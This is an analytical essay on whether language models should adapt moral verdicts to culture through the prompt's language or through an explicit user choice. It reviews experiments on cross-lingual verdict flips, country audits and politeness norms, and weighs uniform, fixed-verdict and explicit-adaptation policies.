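# Adapting a language model's values to culture by the user's open choice instead of by the language of the prompt

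## What would it mean to make cultural adaptation explicit?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text in many languages, and people use those languages to ask them for advice, including moral advice about whether a friend deserves an apology or a parent went too far. Cultural adaptation is any change in such an answer that fits it to the values or customs of a particular society. It can happen without the user requesting it. For example, a model may give different moral advice in English and Chinese, with no notice to the user that the language caused the difference. Making the adaptation explicit would mean telling users about it and letting them choose the cultural perspective.

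*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she first takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the son has dated her for only six months. A language model condemned the parents' ultimatum when asked about the story in English but supported them when asked about the Chinese translation. Its reasoning stressed equality in English and loyalty in Chinese. The example comes from an experiment with thirteen models and about 1,900 dilemmas, in English and Chinese only. The researchers do not name the model that reversed its judgment, so the case illustrates the problem but is little evidence of how common it is.

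Li and colleagues also leave open whether the reversal is a flaw. A model that answers differently in Chinese might be adjusting properly to Chinese norms, and bilingual people also judge moral dilemmas somewhat differently in their second language. Either way, they worry that users get different verdicts "without knowing it".

### Verdict and presentation

The verdict is the judgment or recommendation in an answer, here that the parents acted wrongly or that they acted reasonably. The presentation is everything that can change without changing the verdict, including the language, tone, politeness, examples and order of the points. Two answers can both fault the parents even if one starts by granting that they have reason to worry about their son and the other starts with the girlfriend's humiliation.

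Presentation matters apart from content. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) describes a model that replies to a Korean user with a breezy "Good question!" in Korean. Such a reply can be grammatical and still follow English manners. Fixing this doesn't require changing what the answer recommends. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* similarly allows localization to affect "language or tone" but not the substance or balance of the facts presented. That rule is about facts, and a moral verdict is not obviously a fact, so the rule settles less about the paternity test than it might seem to.

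The line between the two is sometimes blurry. An answer that defends the parents for five paragraphs and faults them in the last line has technically kept its verdict, but most readers would get the opposite impression. Experiments tend to avoid this by forcing a choice. Li and colleagues, for example, required a plain yes or no on whether each story's author had acted wrongly, which makes verdicts easy to compare. An ordinary chatbot reply may hedge so much that two readers disagree about what it recommended.

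### A language is not a culture

Changing a model's verdict with the language of the prompt could only serve users if the language were decent evidence of their values. Some researchers assume that it is. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) treats each language as a stand-in for its dominant culture, but acknowledges that people speak French in Senegal as well as in France and that Egyptians may give their opinions online in English. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption for their experiments and admit that language is a "noisy proxy".

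Models appear to make this inference as well. In another of Li and colleagues' stories, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who have moved in after losing their apartment, to stop showering together. The model faulted her in English but sided with her in Chinese, explaining that shared bathing "can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the English post places this family in China. The Chinese version may have contained hints that they were Chinese, because the researchers let their translator adapt cultural details (in one story, YouTube clips became videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform). The researchers also chose this story because the verdict changed with the language. Still, the model's explanation is an unusually clear example of inferring culture from language.

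The language of a prompt doesn't reliably identify the user's culture. *Culture is Everywhere* points out that one language can serve many cultures and one culture can use many languages. Spanish, for example, is the language of Madrid, Havana and Lima. English speakers share no single set of values, which is one reason *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) sorts cultures by region and runs its tests only in English. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) uses the example of Luxembourg, which has three official languages, Luxembourgish, French and German, and does its legal business in French. A resident's values don't change when she drafts a legal letter in French and then chats with a neighbour in Luxembourgish.

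In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) had models answer survey questions on behalf of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, 14 of them Arabic-speaking. The models gave the same answer for all 14 on 66.5% of the questions when prompted in Arabic, and on 46.5% when prompted in English. Answer scales with few steps probably explain some of these ties, but not the gap between the two languages. The models' answers for Iraq and Sudan were nearly the same, though human surveys show real differences among the countries. So a Sudanese user who writes in Arabic may get an answer for a generic Arab public, even if she says where she lives.

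People who write in a second language have the reverse problem. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) translated 1,623 Arabic prompts into English and Chinese, and an automated scorer rated the models' answers for cultural appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5. Google's Gemini 3.1, the strongest model in Arabic, fell from 3.92 to 3.26 in English and to 3.07 in Chinese. Scores dropped for every model except Qwen3-30B, whose Arabic is weak. The scorer was trained on Arabic text, so the researchers translated the answers back into Arabic before scoring them. That step might have lowered the scores a little, although a human audit found that it preserved what the scorer was meant to detect. Going by these scores, an Arabic speaker who switches to English gets answers that fit her less well, even though her values haven't changed.

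Country is a better guide than language in some of these cases, but in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn against treating country, language, values and practices as interchangeable stand-ins for culture. People in the same country disagree about paternity tests, for example.

### Four policies

A little notation keeps the options apart. Write the verdict as a function of three things:

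verdict = f(question, language, setting)

The question is the content of the dilemma, ideally the same in every translation. The language covers both the language of the prompt and the language in which the model writes its reasoning before it answers. These usually match in ordinary use, so Li and colleagues had to make them differ to study them separately. The setting is a stored or stated choice of cultural or moral perspective that the user can see, change and switch off. When nobody has chosen a perspective, the setting is empty and the model's answer is its default.

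| Policy | Verdict depends on | Presentation depends on | The paternity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | question | question, apart from translation | Everyone reads that the parents acted wrongly, in the same terms, whatever their language or setting. |
| Language-triggered adaptation | question and language | question and language | English users read that the parents acted wrongly and Chinese users that they acted reasonably, though neither asked for a difference. |
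| Explicit adaptation | question and setting | question, language and setting | A user who has chosen a perspective that puts family loyalty first reads that the parents acted reasonably, in English and Chinese alike, with a note naming that perspective. |
| Fixed verdict | question | question, language and setting | Everyone reads that the parents acted wrongly, but the Chinese answer may begin with the parents' worries and use more deferential wording. |

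The choice of "wrongly" for the uniform and fixed-verdict rows is arbitrary. A developer could side with the parents everywhere and still follow either policy. The two policies are the same with respect to f and differ only in how much the presentation may vary.

The notation also gives a test. Hold the question and the setting constant, change the language, and count how often the verdict changes. Researchers call this share the flip rate. Under explicit adaptation it should be zero:

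f(question, English, setting) = f(question, Chinese, setting)

If the user changes the setting instead, some verdicts should change. A model could fail by ignoring the user's chosen perspective, or by following it in English but departing from it in Chinese.

The formula leaves out disclosure. A company could guess a user's culture from her phone's location, store the guess where she cannot see it, and make the verdict depend only on the question and that guess. This system would pass the flip test, but the user never chose the perspective and cannot switch it off. The adaptation would still be hidden, but based on location instead of language. Adaptation is therefore explicit only if the verdict does not depend on the prompt's language and the user knows what it does depend on.

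One common way to supply a perspective is to state it in the prompt, for example "I live in Turkey", which researchers call cultural prompting. Veselovsky and colleagues compared the effect of this kind of cue with that of language alone. In their opening example, OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is and answered orange, as an American would. Asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. The model had the local knowledge, but the Japanese language alone did not bring it out. The language of a prompt can therefore fail to trigger cultural adaptation when users want it, as well as trigger it when they don't. The pumpkin question has an answer that can be looked up, though, unlike the question of whether the parents were right.

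Naming a country can also add a relevant fact to the case. If the son and his girlfriend live somewhere that restricts private paternity tests, good advice should mention the law under any of the four policies. A user who types "I live in Turkey" may be supplying a fact like this, asking the model to weigh the same facts from a different perspective, or both, and the model has to guess which.

### Two objections

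According to the consistency objection, the same question should not get a different moral answer because someone asked it in another language. Translating the story doesn't change what the parents did to the woman or why, so if their ultimatum was wrong, it was wrong in Chinese too. If the son asked the model in English and his parents asked it in Chinese, the model would back each side, and each would take its answer for an impartial opinion. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) start from a broader version of this principle, that the language people use should not put them at a systematic disadvantage. They put 20 advice questions with no cultural content to five small and medium-sized models in six languages. Another model, acting as judge, could match most of the answers to the culture associated with the language of the question, even after the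 answers were translated into English. The result is coarse, because the judge had to pick from six broad labels such as "African", but it suggests that the problem extends beyond moral dilemmas to everyday advice on topics such as health, business and education.

The respect objection is that giving everyone one answer imposes one culture's values on people who do not share them. Reasonable people, and whole societies, weigh family loyalty against equal treatment differently, and a single verdict on the parents has to take its ranking of the two from somewhere. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that many models "skew male, White, American, liberal, and wealthy in perspective". More training in a language does not reliably fix this. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared model answers with survey data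 in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese and found no consistent link between how well a model handles a language and how closely its answers match local opinion. The model would then tell a user whose society ranks loyalty and equal treatment the other way, in her own language, that her family's standards are mistaken, though its makers never asked her. Zahraei and colleagues take no position on which values a model should express, but they argue that developers are already choosing whose values the default carries and that "no one outside the pipeline was asked".

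A uniform policy answers the consistency objection but is open to the respect objection. Language-triggered adaptation can claim to show some respect for Chinese users, at least those who share the values the model attributes to them, but it is inconsistent across languages. Explicit adaptation is attractive because it seems to offer both consistency and respect. The language of the prompt no longer changes the model's verdict, and no user has to accept a ranking of values she did not choose.

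### Three kinds of pluralism

Explicit adaptation is one of a larger family of proposals, whose standard names come from Sorensen and colleagues' 2024 paper. Overton pluralism means answering a contested question by presenting the range of reasonable views. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective someone has specified. Distributional pluralism means giving different answers in the same proportions as a chosen population does.

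Steerable pluralism is the closest of these to explicit adaptation. Sorensen and colleagues write a steerable model as M(x, a), where x is the question and a is the chosen attribute, such as a shared culture, a school of thought or a particular value. The function f adds language as a separate input, so that we can require language to make no difference. The definition of a setting adds that the user controls a. The other two kinds of pluralism change what f returns. An Overton-pluralist answer to the paternity test would give the case for and against the parents without choosing a side. Under distributional pluralism, if 70% of some population sided with the parents, about seven in ten users would be told that the parents were right, and a user who asked twice might get both verdicts.

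## How reliable is language as a signal of the values a user wants?

Even when a language is good evidence of a user's values, adapting to it helps the user only if prompting in that language moves the model towards those values. Most experiments test only how the model responds to the language, not how well the language indicates what the user values.

### Judging the same story in English and Chinese

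The paternity-test story comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues. They collected 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and rewrote 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark in the same first-person form. Language models translated each set into the other language, and thirteen models judged the narrators in both languages. On the Reddit posts, nine models faulted fewer narrators in Chinese than in English, and four faulted more. On the benchmark dilemmas, twelve faulted fewer in Chinese.

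This comparison can't show whether a model reads the Chinese story differently or reasons about it differently. The researchers therefore crossed story language with reasoning language for nine of the models, which gives four combinations. (Two of the other models wrote no reasoning, and two failed to reason in Chinese when instructed to.) The results for Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, show how the method works. These are the shares of Reddit narrators that it faulted:

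| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

For Ernie, an extreme case, switching the reasoning from English to Chinese lowered the share by 21 percentage points for English stories and by 26 for Chinese ones. Switching the story's language changed it by less than 3 points either way. Averaged over the nine models, reasoning language changed the share by 7.16 points on the Reddit posts, and story language changed it by 3.46. On the Chinese-origin stories, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34.

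The language a model reasons in therefore appears to matter about twice as much as the language of the story, but the exact ratio is uncertain. To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers told each model that it was "a native Chinese speaker", which is a hint about identity as well as an instruction about language. Ernie's results suggest that the hint mattered. When the Chinese-origin stories were in Chinese, Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English, by the researchers' count, yet the instruction raised the share of narrators Ernie faulted from 31.5% to 43.6%. Among the six models that nearly always followed the instructions, the ratio was about 1.5 instead of 2.

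Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. For xAI's Grok 4, the share of Reddit narrators judged at fault in English stories differs by 19 percentage points between English and Chinese reasoning. That would require at least 19% of its verdicts to change with the reasoning language, but the reported figure is only 12%. The general pattern probably holds, since a repeat of the Reddit experiment with Google Translate and eight of the models found a similar ratio, 2.3.

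The shares also don't show most of what individual users would notice. If changing the language turns ten verdicts from "wrong" to "reasonable" and ten others the opposite way, the overall share stays the same, but twenty people get a different answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 faulted 42.7% of the Reddit narrators in English and 44.8% in Chinese, but 15.6% of its individual verdicts changed. Taking the higher figure from each model's two sets, the share of verdicts that changed between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions ranged from 16.2% for GLM-4.6 to 36.5% for Ernie.

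Changing only the story's language flipped about 18% of verdicts on the Reddit posts, averaged over the nine models, and changing only the reasoning language flipped about the same share. On the Chinese-origin stories, the averages were 16% for story language and 13% for reasoning language. Reasoning language still shifts the overall balance of verdicts more because its flips tend to go in one direction. On the Reddit posts, about two thirds of them went towards finding the narrator blameless.

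Some of these flips may have little to do with Chinese. In a close case, a small difference in wording can change the verdict, and the experiment ran each prompt only once. The choice of translator also mattered. With Google Translate, the average drop in faulted narrators from English to Chinese was 2.6 points instead of 5.6. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which tests eight newer models including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 sol, can separate these causes. It uses two machine translations of each story in each language and repeats some prompts. If a verdict changes between two Chinese translations of the same story, the change of language can't be the reason.

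### More lenient, with much the same priorities

Li and colleagues also asked what the models were weighing. Five language models scored each story on moral dimensions such as care, equality, loyalty and purity, with authority split into family authority and institutional authority, making seven in all. The researchers then fitted an equation to each model's verdicts in each language condition:

log-odds of "acted wrongly" = severity + sum of (weight × score) over the seven dimensions

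The weights show which considerations make a model harsher or more forgiving, and the severity term shows how harsh it is before any of those considerations apply. The order of the weights mostly stayed the same across language conditions, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. With seven weights, that is roughly three swaps between neighbours. If a model had adopted a different morality in Chinese, the order should have changed more, with loyalty perhaps ranking above equality.

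The severity term changed much more. Ernie's fell from +0.22 in English to −0.94 in Chinese, which lowers the chance of a "wrong" verdict from about 55% to 28% for a story that scores zero on every dimension. Ernie's weight on care barely changed, from −0.76 to −0.80.

On average, the models kept the same priorities in Chinese but judged more leniently. This undercuts the most natural defence of the Chinese verdicts, that they reflect Chinese values. Since the narrator is the person asking, more lenient verdicts mean that more users are told they did nothing wrong. Shorter reasoning may explain some of the leniency. The written reasoning was about a quarter as long in Chinese, counted in characters, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Chinese conveys more per character, but the models may also have reasoned less.

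The models' greater leniency in Chinese did not bring them closer to Chinese judges. In the Chinese-origin set, the benchmark's labels mark half the narrators as at fault. The thirteen models faulted about 33% on average in English and 29% in Chinese, which is further from the benchmark. The 50% figure is a loose standard, because the researchers derived it by converting multiple-choice answers into yes or no.

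The researchers are inconsistent about this. In their discussion they write that models "do not adopt a different moral framework in Chinese", but in their conclusion they write that the reasoning language activates "genuinely different moral frameworks". The second claim rests on three hand-picked cases, including the story of the shared shower. In another, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every controversial thread about a public figure. In English the model called this censorship, but in Chinese it excused the deletions, noting that in China "social media management emphasizes maintaining a clean cyberspace". Users may care more about such cases than about an average, but the equations cover all the stories and so are better evidence of what usually happens.

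### Language against a stated country

An experiment with only English and Chinese can't show whether a model responds to the language or to the country it suggests. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, separated the two. The audit put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users in ten countries. In one, a family presses the user to accept an arranged marriage, and in another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need help. There were four conditions:

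- English with no country, for the United States only;
- the local language with no country;
- the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India";
- English with the same sentence.

Comparing the last two isolates the effect of language, because the stated country stays the same. Two other language models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

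With the country fixed, using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist by 0.14 points and Gemini's more individualist by 0.14. GPT-5.4's advice shifted by 0.09 in the same direction as Gemini's, but this was not statistically significant. These effects are small on a scale that spans four points. After a standard correction for running three tests, Gemini's would no longer be significant and Claude's would be borderline. If the effects are real, they are a problem for treating language as a cultural signal, because a user who switches from English to Korean might get more family-minded advice from one company's model and less from another's, even though her country and values haven't changed.

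Stating the country often made a larger difference. The table shows the average scores for five of the countries, next to benchmarks that Jeripity Venkata derived from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey. The last column shows the average of the ten benchmarks for each country.

| Country (language) | Local language only | Local language and country | English and country | Survey benchmark |
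|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 | 2.05 |
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 | 2.22 |
| Mexico (Spanish) | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| Germany (German) | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 4.11 |

Nigeria has the largest gap of the ten countries. Advice to Nigerian users was on average 1.85 points more individualist than the benchmark, compared with 0.76 for the whole sample. The prompt's language could not narrow this gap because the Nigerian prompts were already in English. Naming Nigeria narrowed it by only 0.4 points.

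Japan is the one country where the advice was too collectivist, by 0.43 points on average. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes in the training data of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan, which don't match how Japanese people answer surveys today. In the table, Japanese prompts that named no country came within about 0.2 points of the benchmark. Naming Japan made the match worse, widening the gap to 0.5 in Japanese and 0.6 in English, even though it was a more explicit signal. Presumably the models could already infer from the language where the user lived, and naming the country strengthened the effect of the stereotype.

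Both findings depend on crude benchmarks. Each dilemma is tied to a single survey question, so the arranged-marriage dilemma, for example, is judged against what people in a country think of divorce. Japan's benchmark is exactly 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas. The paper explains this as an average at the end of the survey's response scale, but a country could only average 5.00 if every respondent gave the most extreme answer. Whatever caused this error, a benchmark of 5 makes any lower answer count as too collectivist. Nigeria has the opposite problem on the two marriage dilemmas, where its benchmark is 1.00. Nigeria's gap is so wide that it would probably remain with better benchmarks, but I'm less sure that Japan's would.

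The two models that scored the answers agreed only moderately (correlation 0.575). Their prompt included the user's country, which may have influenced their scores. No native speakers checked the answers or the Google Translate translations. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and uses only ten dilemmas.

### Tests that found little change

Other tests found that language made little difference. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, an article in the magazine The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on fifteen questions based on the World Values Survey. Human translators put the questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and each model answered each question three times per language. Most answers were very similar. When a wife asked whether it was her fault that her husband had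 hit her, every model said in every language that it was not. In English, Chinese and Arabic, GPT-4o gave a parent who disapproved of a gay son much the same advice, which was to listen without judging.

One exception was DeepSeek's response to a user planning to attend a protest. In English it encouraged the user, while in Chinese it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going. GPT-4o did not do this in Chinese, so the cause seems to be DeepSeek more than the language. When asked which qualities children should learn, GPT-4o put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. But DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese, and Piper concluded that people are too quick to attribute random variation to culture.

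She also noticed that Claude, in its chat window, reasoned in English about questions in other languages and then translated its answer. If other models do the same, that could explain why they sounded so alike. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, the two models that failed to reason in Chinese in Li and colleagues' study, still changed about 17% of their verdicts on the Reddit posts when the story and instructions were in Chinese.

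The type of question probably explains more. Developers train models to answer firmly about domestic violence and equal rights, and a firm answer tends to stay the same across languages. The Reddit posts describe personal quarrels, and the models had to answer yes or no. In a close case, a slight change in how a model weighs the quarrel can reverse a yes-or-no verdict, but it might change only a sentence or two of a longer reply. Piper also judged similarity by reading the answers, which would tend to miss small shifts.

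In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked four older models, in English and Chinese, whether they agreed with 281 claims from an online debate site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They sorted the claims along the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture. Of the 24 comparisons between English and Chinese, they name four as statistically significant, two for GPT-4.1 and two for DeepSeek-R1. In one of the four, DeepSeek-R1 was less accepting of unequal power in Chinese than in English, although surveys put China well above the United States on that dimension.

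The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists. Some dimensions had few claims (one had only 24), so the test could easily miss a moderate shift. No Chinese speaker checked the machine translations. The scores are also averages, which can hide individual reversals, as the overall shares did for Claude Sonnet 4. If a model's answers about internships and the length of the working year shifted in opposite directions, its score could stay the same.

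A study of image generators supports the same conclusion. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave six systems prompts that leave the values of a scene open, such as a teacher and students talking in a classroom. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese never changed which values the images tended to favour, such as equality over hierarchy. Setting the scene in China had more effect, but it mostly changed how strongly the images expressed the same values.

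None of these comparisons shows whether a model's answers in a language match the judgments of the people who speak it. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Model, Many Morals* with thirteen open-weight models. One of their four benchmarks consists of dilemmas that people judged in their own languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those judgments, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If writing in Hindi brought out the views of Hindi speakers, the Hindi score should be much higher. The models may have been poor at Hindi, since most were fairly small, but the result is the same for a Hindi speaker who wants advice that fits her values.

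Farid and colleagues also compared the reasoning of one of the stronger models across the six languages. Arguments from consequences were the most common in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty were. Much as in the English-Chinese experiment, the verdicts varied more than the reasoning behind them.

### The case for using language anyway

Language has a great advantage as a cue because it requires no extra effort from the user. Every prompt has a language, but few people describe their culture before asking a question about their marriage. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) warns against treating language as a reliable index of culture but concedes that, when nothing else is available, it carries the cultural information "by necessity rather than by design". Researchers rely on language for the same reason. *CultureMINE* (2026)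 surveyed work on culture in language technology and found that 72.8% of the papers used language as their main stand-in for culture, and 22.2% used geography.

Language also often indicates location. Most people who write in Japanese live in Japan, and a prompt in Hindi very probably comes from India or from someone with close ties to it. For some questions, a model needs to know where the user is. The platform administrator who asks in Chinese about deleting threads, for example, may well work under Chinese internet rules, and sensible advice would take those rules into account.

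The audit's Hindi scores are the best evidence for language as a cue. With no country stated, responses to Hindi prompts averaged 3.15, while those in every other local language averaged between 3.90 and 4.17. Naming India changed the Hindi average little, so the language alone seems to have caused most of the shift. This suggests that language can sometimes have much the same effect as stating a country, though it doesn't prove that the models had picked up Indian values, because Hindi's more formal register may have contributed and the judges knew that the user was Indian.

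Ignoring language also has a drawback, because a model without cultural cues falls back on a default that suits some people better than others. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three open models given no cultural cue fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries, including Australia and the United States, 22 to 26 percentage points better than those of other countries. Defenders of language-triggered adaptation can reasonably argue that a rough guess about a Hindi speaker's values is better than assuming she holds Australian ones.

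### Where the cue fails

Guessing a user's values from the language of the prompt works worst for languages that many countries share. In the audit, Spanish prompts drew an average of 4.05, and naming Mexico lowered it to 3.52, almost exactly the benchmark. The guess is even less reliable in English. When a Nigerian woman asks in English about her husband's objections to her career, the language doesn't indicate that she is Nigerian, and Nigeria had the largest gap of the ten countries.

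In Arabic, the problem can persist even when a user names her country. Zahraei and colleagues found models giving the same answer on behalf of 14 Arabic-speaking countries. They also searched inside the models for patterns of activity that respond to a particular language or country. In every model they tested, they could detect Arabic, Persian and Turkish more reliably than any single country. That may be why an Arabic prompt can obscure the difference between Iraq and Sudan.

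Language is also an unreliable signal of values for second-language users, who often use English as a working language. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* distinguishes this use of English, as a medium between cultures, from English as a native culture. An Indian engineer may use English with a chatbot all day because her job is in English, then ask it in the same conversation whether to move her father into her home. She asks in English because she was already using it, so the language of her question doesn't indicate what she thinks children owe their parents.

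The shift in bilinguals' own moral judgments doesn't justify changing a model's values with the prompt language either, because it depends on the language being foreign to the speaker. A model usually can't tell from a fluent English prompt whether English is foreign to the user.

The language that emigrants and their children write in may not indicate their values at all. A woman who grew up in Lyon with Moroccan parents might write in Arabic for help wording a message to her grandmother, yet hold views on marriage much like those of her French colleagues. Her cousin in Casablanca might write in French and disagree with all of those views. None of these experiments had emigrants or second-language speakers ask their own questions, so we can't tell from them how often guessing a user's values from language would fail. The mistakes would repeatedly affect people whose values differ from those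 usually associated with their language, and even users who share a country and a language disagree with one another. If the adaptation is hidden, the woman in Lyon can't know that writing in Arabic changed the advice, so she has no reason to correct it.

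## Can a model keep its verdict and change only tone and examples?

Under a fixed-verdict policy, the model's verdict should be the same in every language, and only the presentation may differ. The woman in Lyon would have nothing to correct, because she would get the same verdict in Arabic as in French. Good human advisers do something similar. A doctor who thinks a patient should stop drinking will say so differently to a student than to a retired judge, but the advice is the same.

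The difficulty is deciding how much can change before the advice itself changes. This table lists the possible changes from least to most disputed.

| What varies | In an answer about the paternity test |
|---|---|
| Language and politeness | The Chinese answer refers to the parents more respectfully. |
| Names and examples | A comparison with a prenuptial agreement becomes one with betrothal gifts. |
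| Local facts | The answer explains whether the law allows a private test and who else could help the girlfriend with rent. |
| Reasons offered | One user reads that the ultimatum treats the girlfriend as an inferior, another that it will divide the family. |
| Verdict | One user reads that the parents acted wrongly, another that they acted reasonably. |

Anyone who defends a fixed verdict must reject the change in the last row, but defenders can disagree about the two rows above it. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the February statement of the localization policy mentioned earlier, allows only the early changes. Tone may vary, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". A model could still follow that rule while condemning the parents in English and defending them in Chinese, as long as it reported every fact of the story accurately and with the same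 balance in both languages.

In the same statement, OpenAI writes that locally relevant AI means, among other things, "reflecting cultural norms and values". It is unclear from the statement whether this covers only manners or also moral advice. The verdict on the parents should stay the same if it covers only manners, but might be allowed to change if it also covers moral advice.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, also limits localization. It ranks principles by authority, and localization must never override any principle above the lowest rank, called a guideline, except to comply with the law. Contextual cues can override guidelines without an explicit request from the user. The definition doesn't exclude the prompt's language as a cue, so a verdict that rested only on guidelines could change with the language without breaking this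 rule. The limit covers OpenAI's own consumer products, and the company encourages outside developers to follow it but doesn't require them to.

### Manners and examples

The case for considering the language of the prompt is strongest in etiquette. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time," but Iranians would expect the passenger to insist on paying. Persian speakers call this ritual politeness taarof, and it also governs how people decline gifts, deflect compliments and make requests.

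*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested five models on 450 short role-plays, 70% of which called for taarof. GPT-4 judged each reply against a description, written in advance, of what Persian custom expects in that scene, and its judgments matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. In the scenes that called for taarof, no model scored above 42% when prompted in English. Prompting in Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o's by 33.1 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 25.2. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and a version of it trained further on Persian text, gained 12.8 and 11.0 points. Eleven native speakers averaged 81.8%, and eleven non-Iranians averaged 42.3%.

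Naming the country made much less difference to the larger models, whose scores hardly changed when the researchers removed "in Iran" from the English prompts. This is the reverse of the pumpkin example, where naming Japan brought out local knowledge that prompting in Japanese did not. Manners probably depend more on wording than facts about vegetables do, so a model writing in Persian can draw on phrases that Persian speakers use in these situations. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may score higher in both languages.

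A developer can teach a model the right manners without relying on the prompt's language. Gohari Sadr and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on taarof directly and report improvements of 21.8% and 42.3% with two training methods. But the training has to target Persian norms rather than general politeness. An automated classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's original replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations in the scenes that called for taarof. Many of the replies that fell short would be polite by English standards, such as accepting an offer the first time.

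A local example can introduce new facts or judgments, even when the change looks harmless. Language models translating stories into Chinese for Li and colleagues turned "frenemy" into "plastic sister", slang for much the same thing. They also adapted a complaint about a sister-in-law who "lives at home" while the narrator's mother-in-law pays many of her bills. In the Chinese version, she is around sixty and "lies flat", slang for giving up on striving. The printed English extract gives no age and doesn't call her idle.

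The researchers present this pair as an acceptable adaptation, and two bilingual reviewers who checked a random sample of the translations found that they kept the moral framing. But a Chinese reader would probably think worse of this sister-in-law before reaching any verdict. A model that localizes the examples in its advice could bias a reader's view of a case in the same way.

### Different circumstances or different standards

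Suppose a passenger asks a chatbot whether to accept the driver's offer of a free ride. In Tehran the right advice is usually to insist on paying, while elsewhere it may be to accept and say thank you. The advice differs because the driver's words mean different things in different places, but both answers can follow from the same standard, that people should not take what the other person doesn't really mean to give.

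The general point can be written as:

verdict = standard(circumstances)

Two verdicts can differ because the circumstances differ, the standards differ, or both. A fixed-verdict policy only makes sense if it allows for different circumstances. Otherwise the model would have to give the same advice to people in different situations, which nobody who raises the consistency objection wants.

The same standard can lead to different advice about divorce in different places. A woman might ask whether to leave a husband who controls all her money. One possible standard is that she should leave once she can do so without putting herself or her children in greater danger. Where the law gives her a share of the property and a fair chance of custody, this standard favours leaving soon. Where she would lose her children and have nowhere to live, it favours preparing first, perhaps with a lawyer or a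 relative she trusts. If a model answered that a wife owes her husband patience whatever the risk, it would be applying a different standard.

A single standard can also give different verdicts on the paternity test, depending on the country. Suppose the standard is that parents may attach a condition to their money only if it protects against a serious mistake that they could not put right later by gentler means. In a country where a court can settle paternity after the birth and order the return of money paid in error, the parents lose little by waiting, so their ultimatum is wrong. If a man who has accepted a child as his own can never undo it, the parents have a much better reason to want certainty beforehand, and their demand might be reasonable under the same standard.

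Local facts could also make the ultimatum harsher. If the second country offers pregnant women no public support, the parents' refusal could leave the girlfriend without money for rent or medical care. Good advice would take both facts into account, whether the conversation is in English or Chinese.

In a second version of the case, the law and the available help stay the same, and only the value given priority changes. The parents acted wrongly if the girlfriend's claim to be treated as an equal comes first, but reasonably if the family's duty to protect its own does. No fact about either country explains the difference. The reversal that Li and colleagues describe looks more like this second version, since the model stressed equality in English and loyalty in Chinese.

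Stating the circumstances in both prompts is a practical way to tell whether the verdicts differ because of circumstances or standards. An English prompt that sets the story in the second country should get the verdict that fits that country. If the English and Chinese verdicts still differ when both prompts give the same law and sources of help, the cause is either a difference in standards or chance. Repeating the prompts would help to rule out chance.

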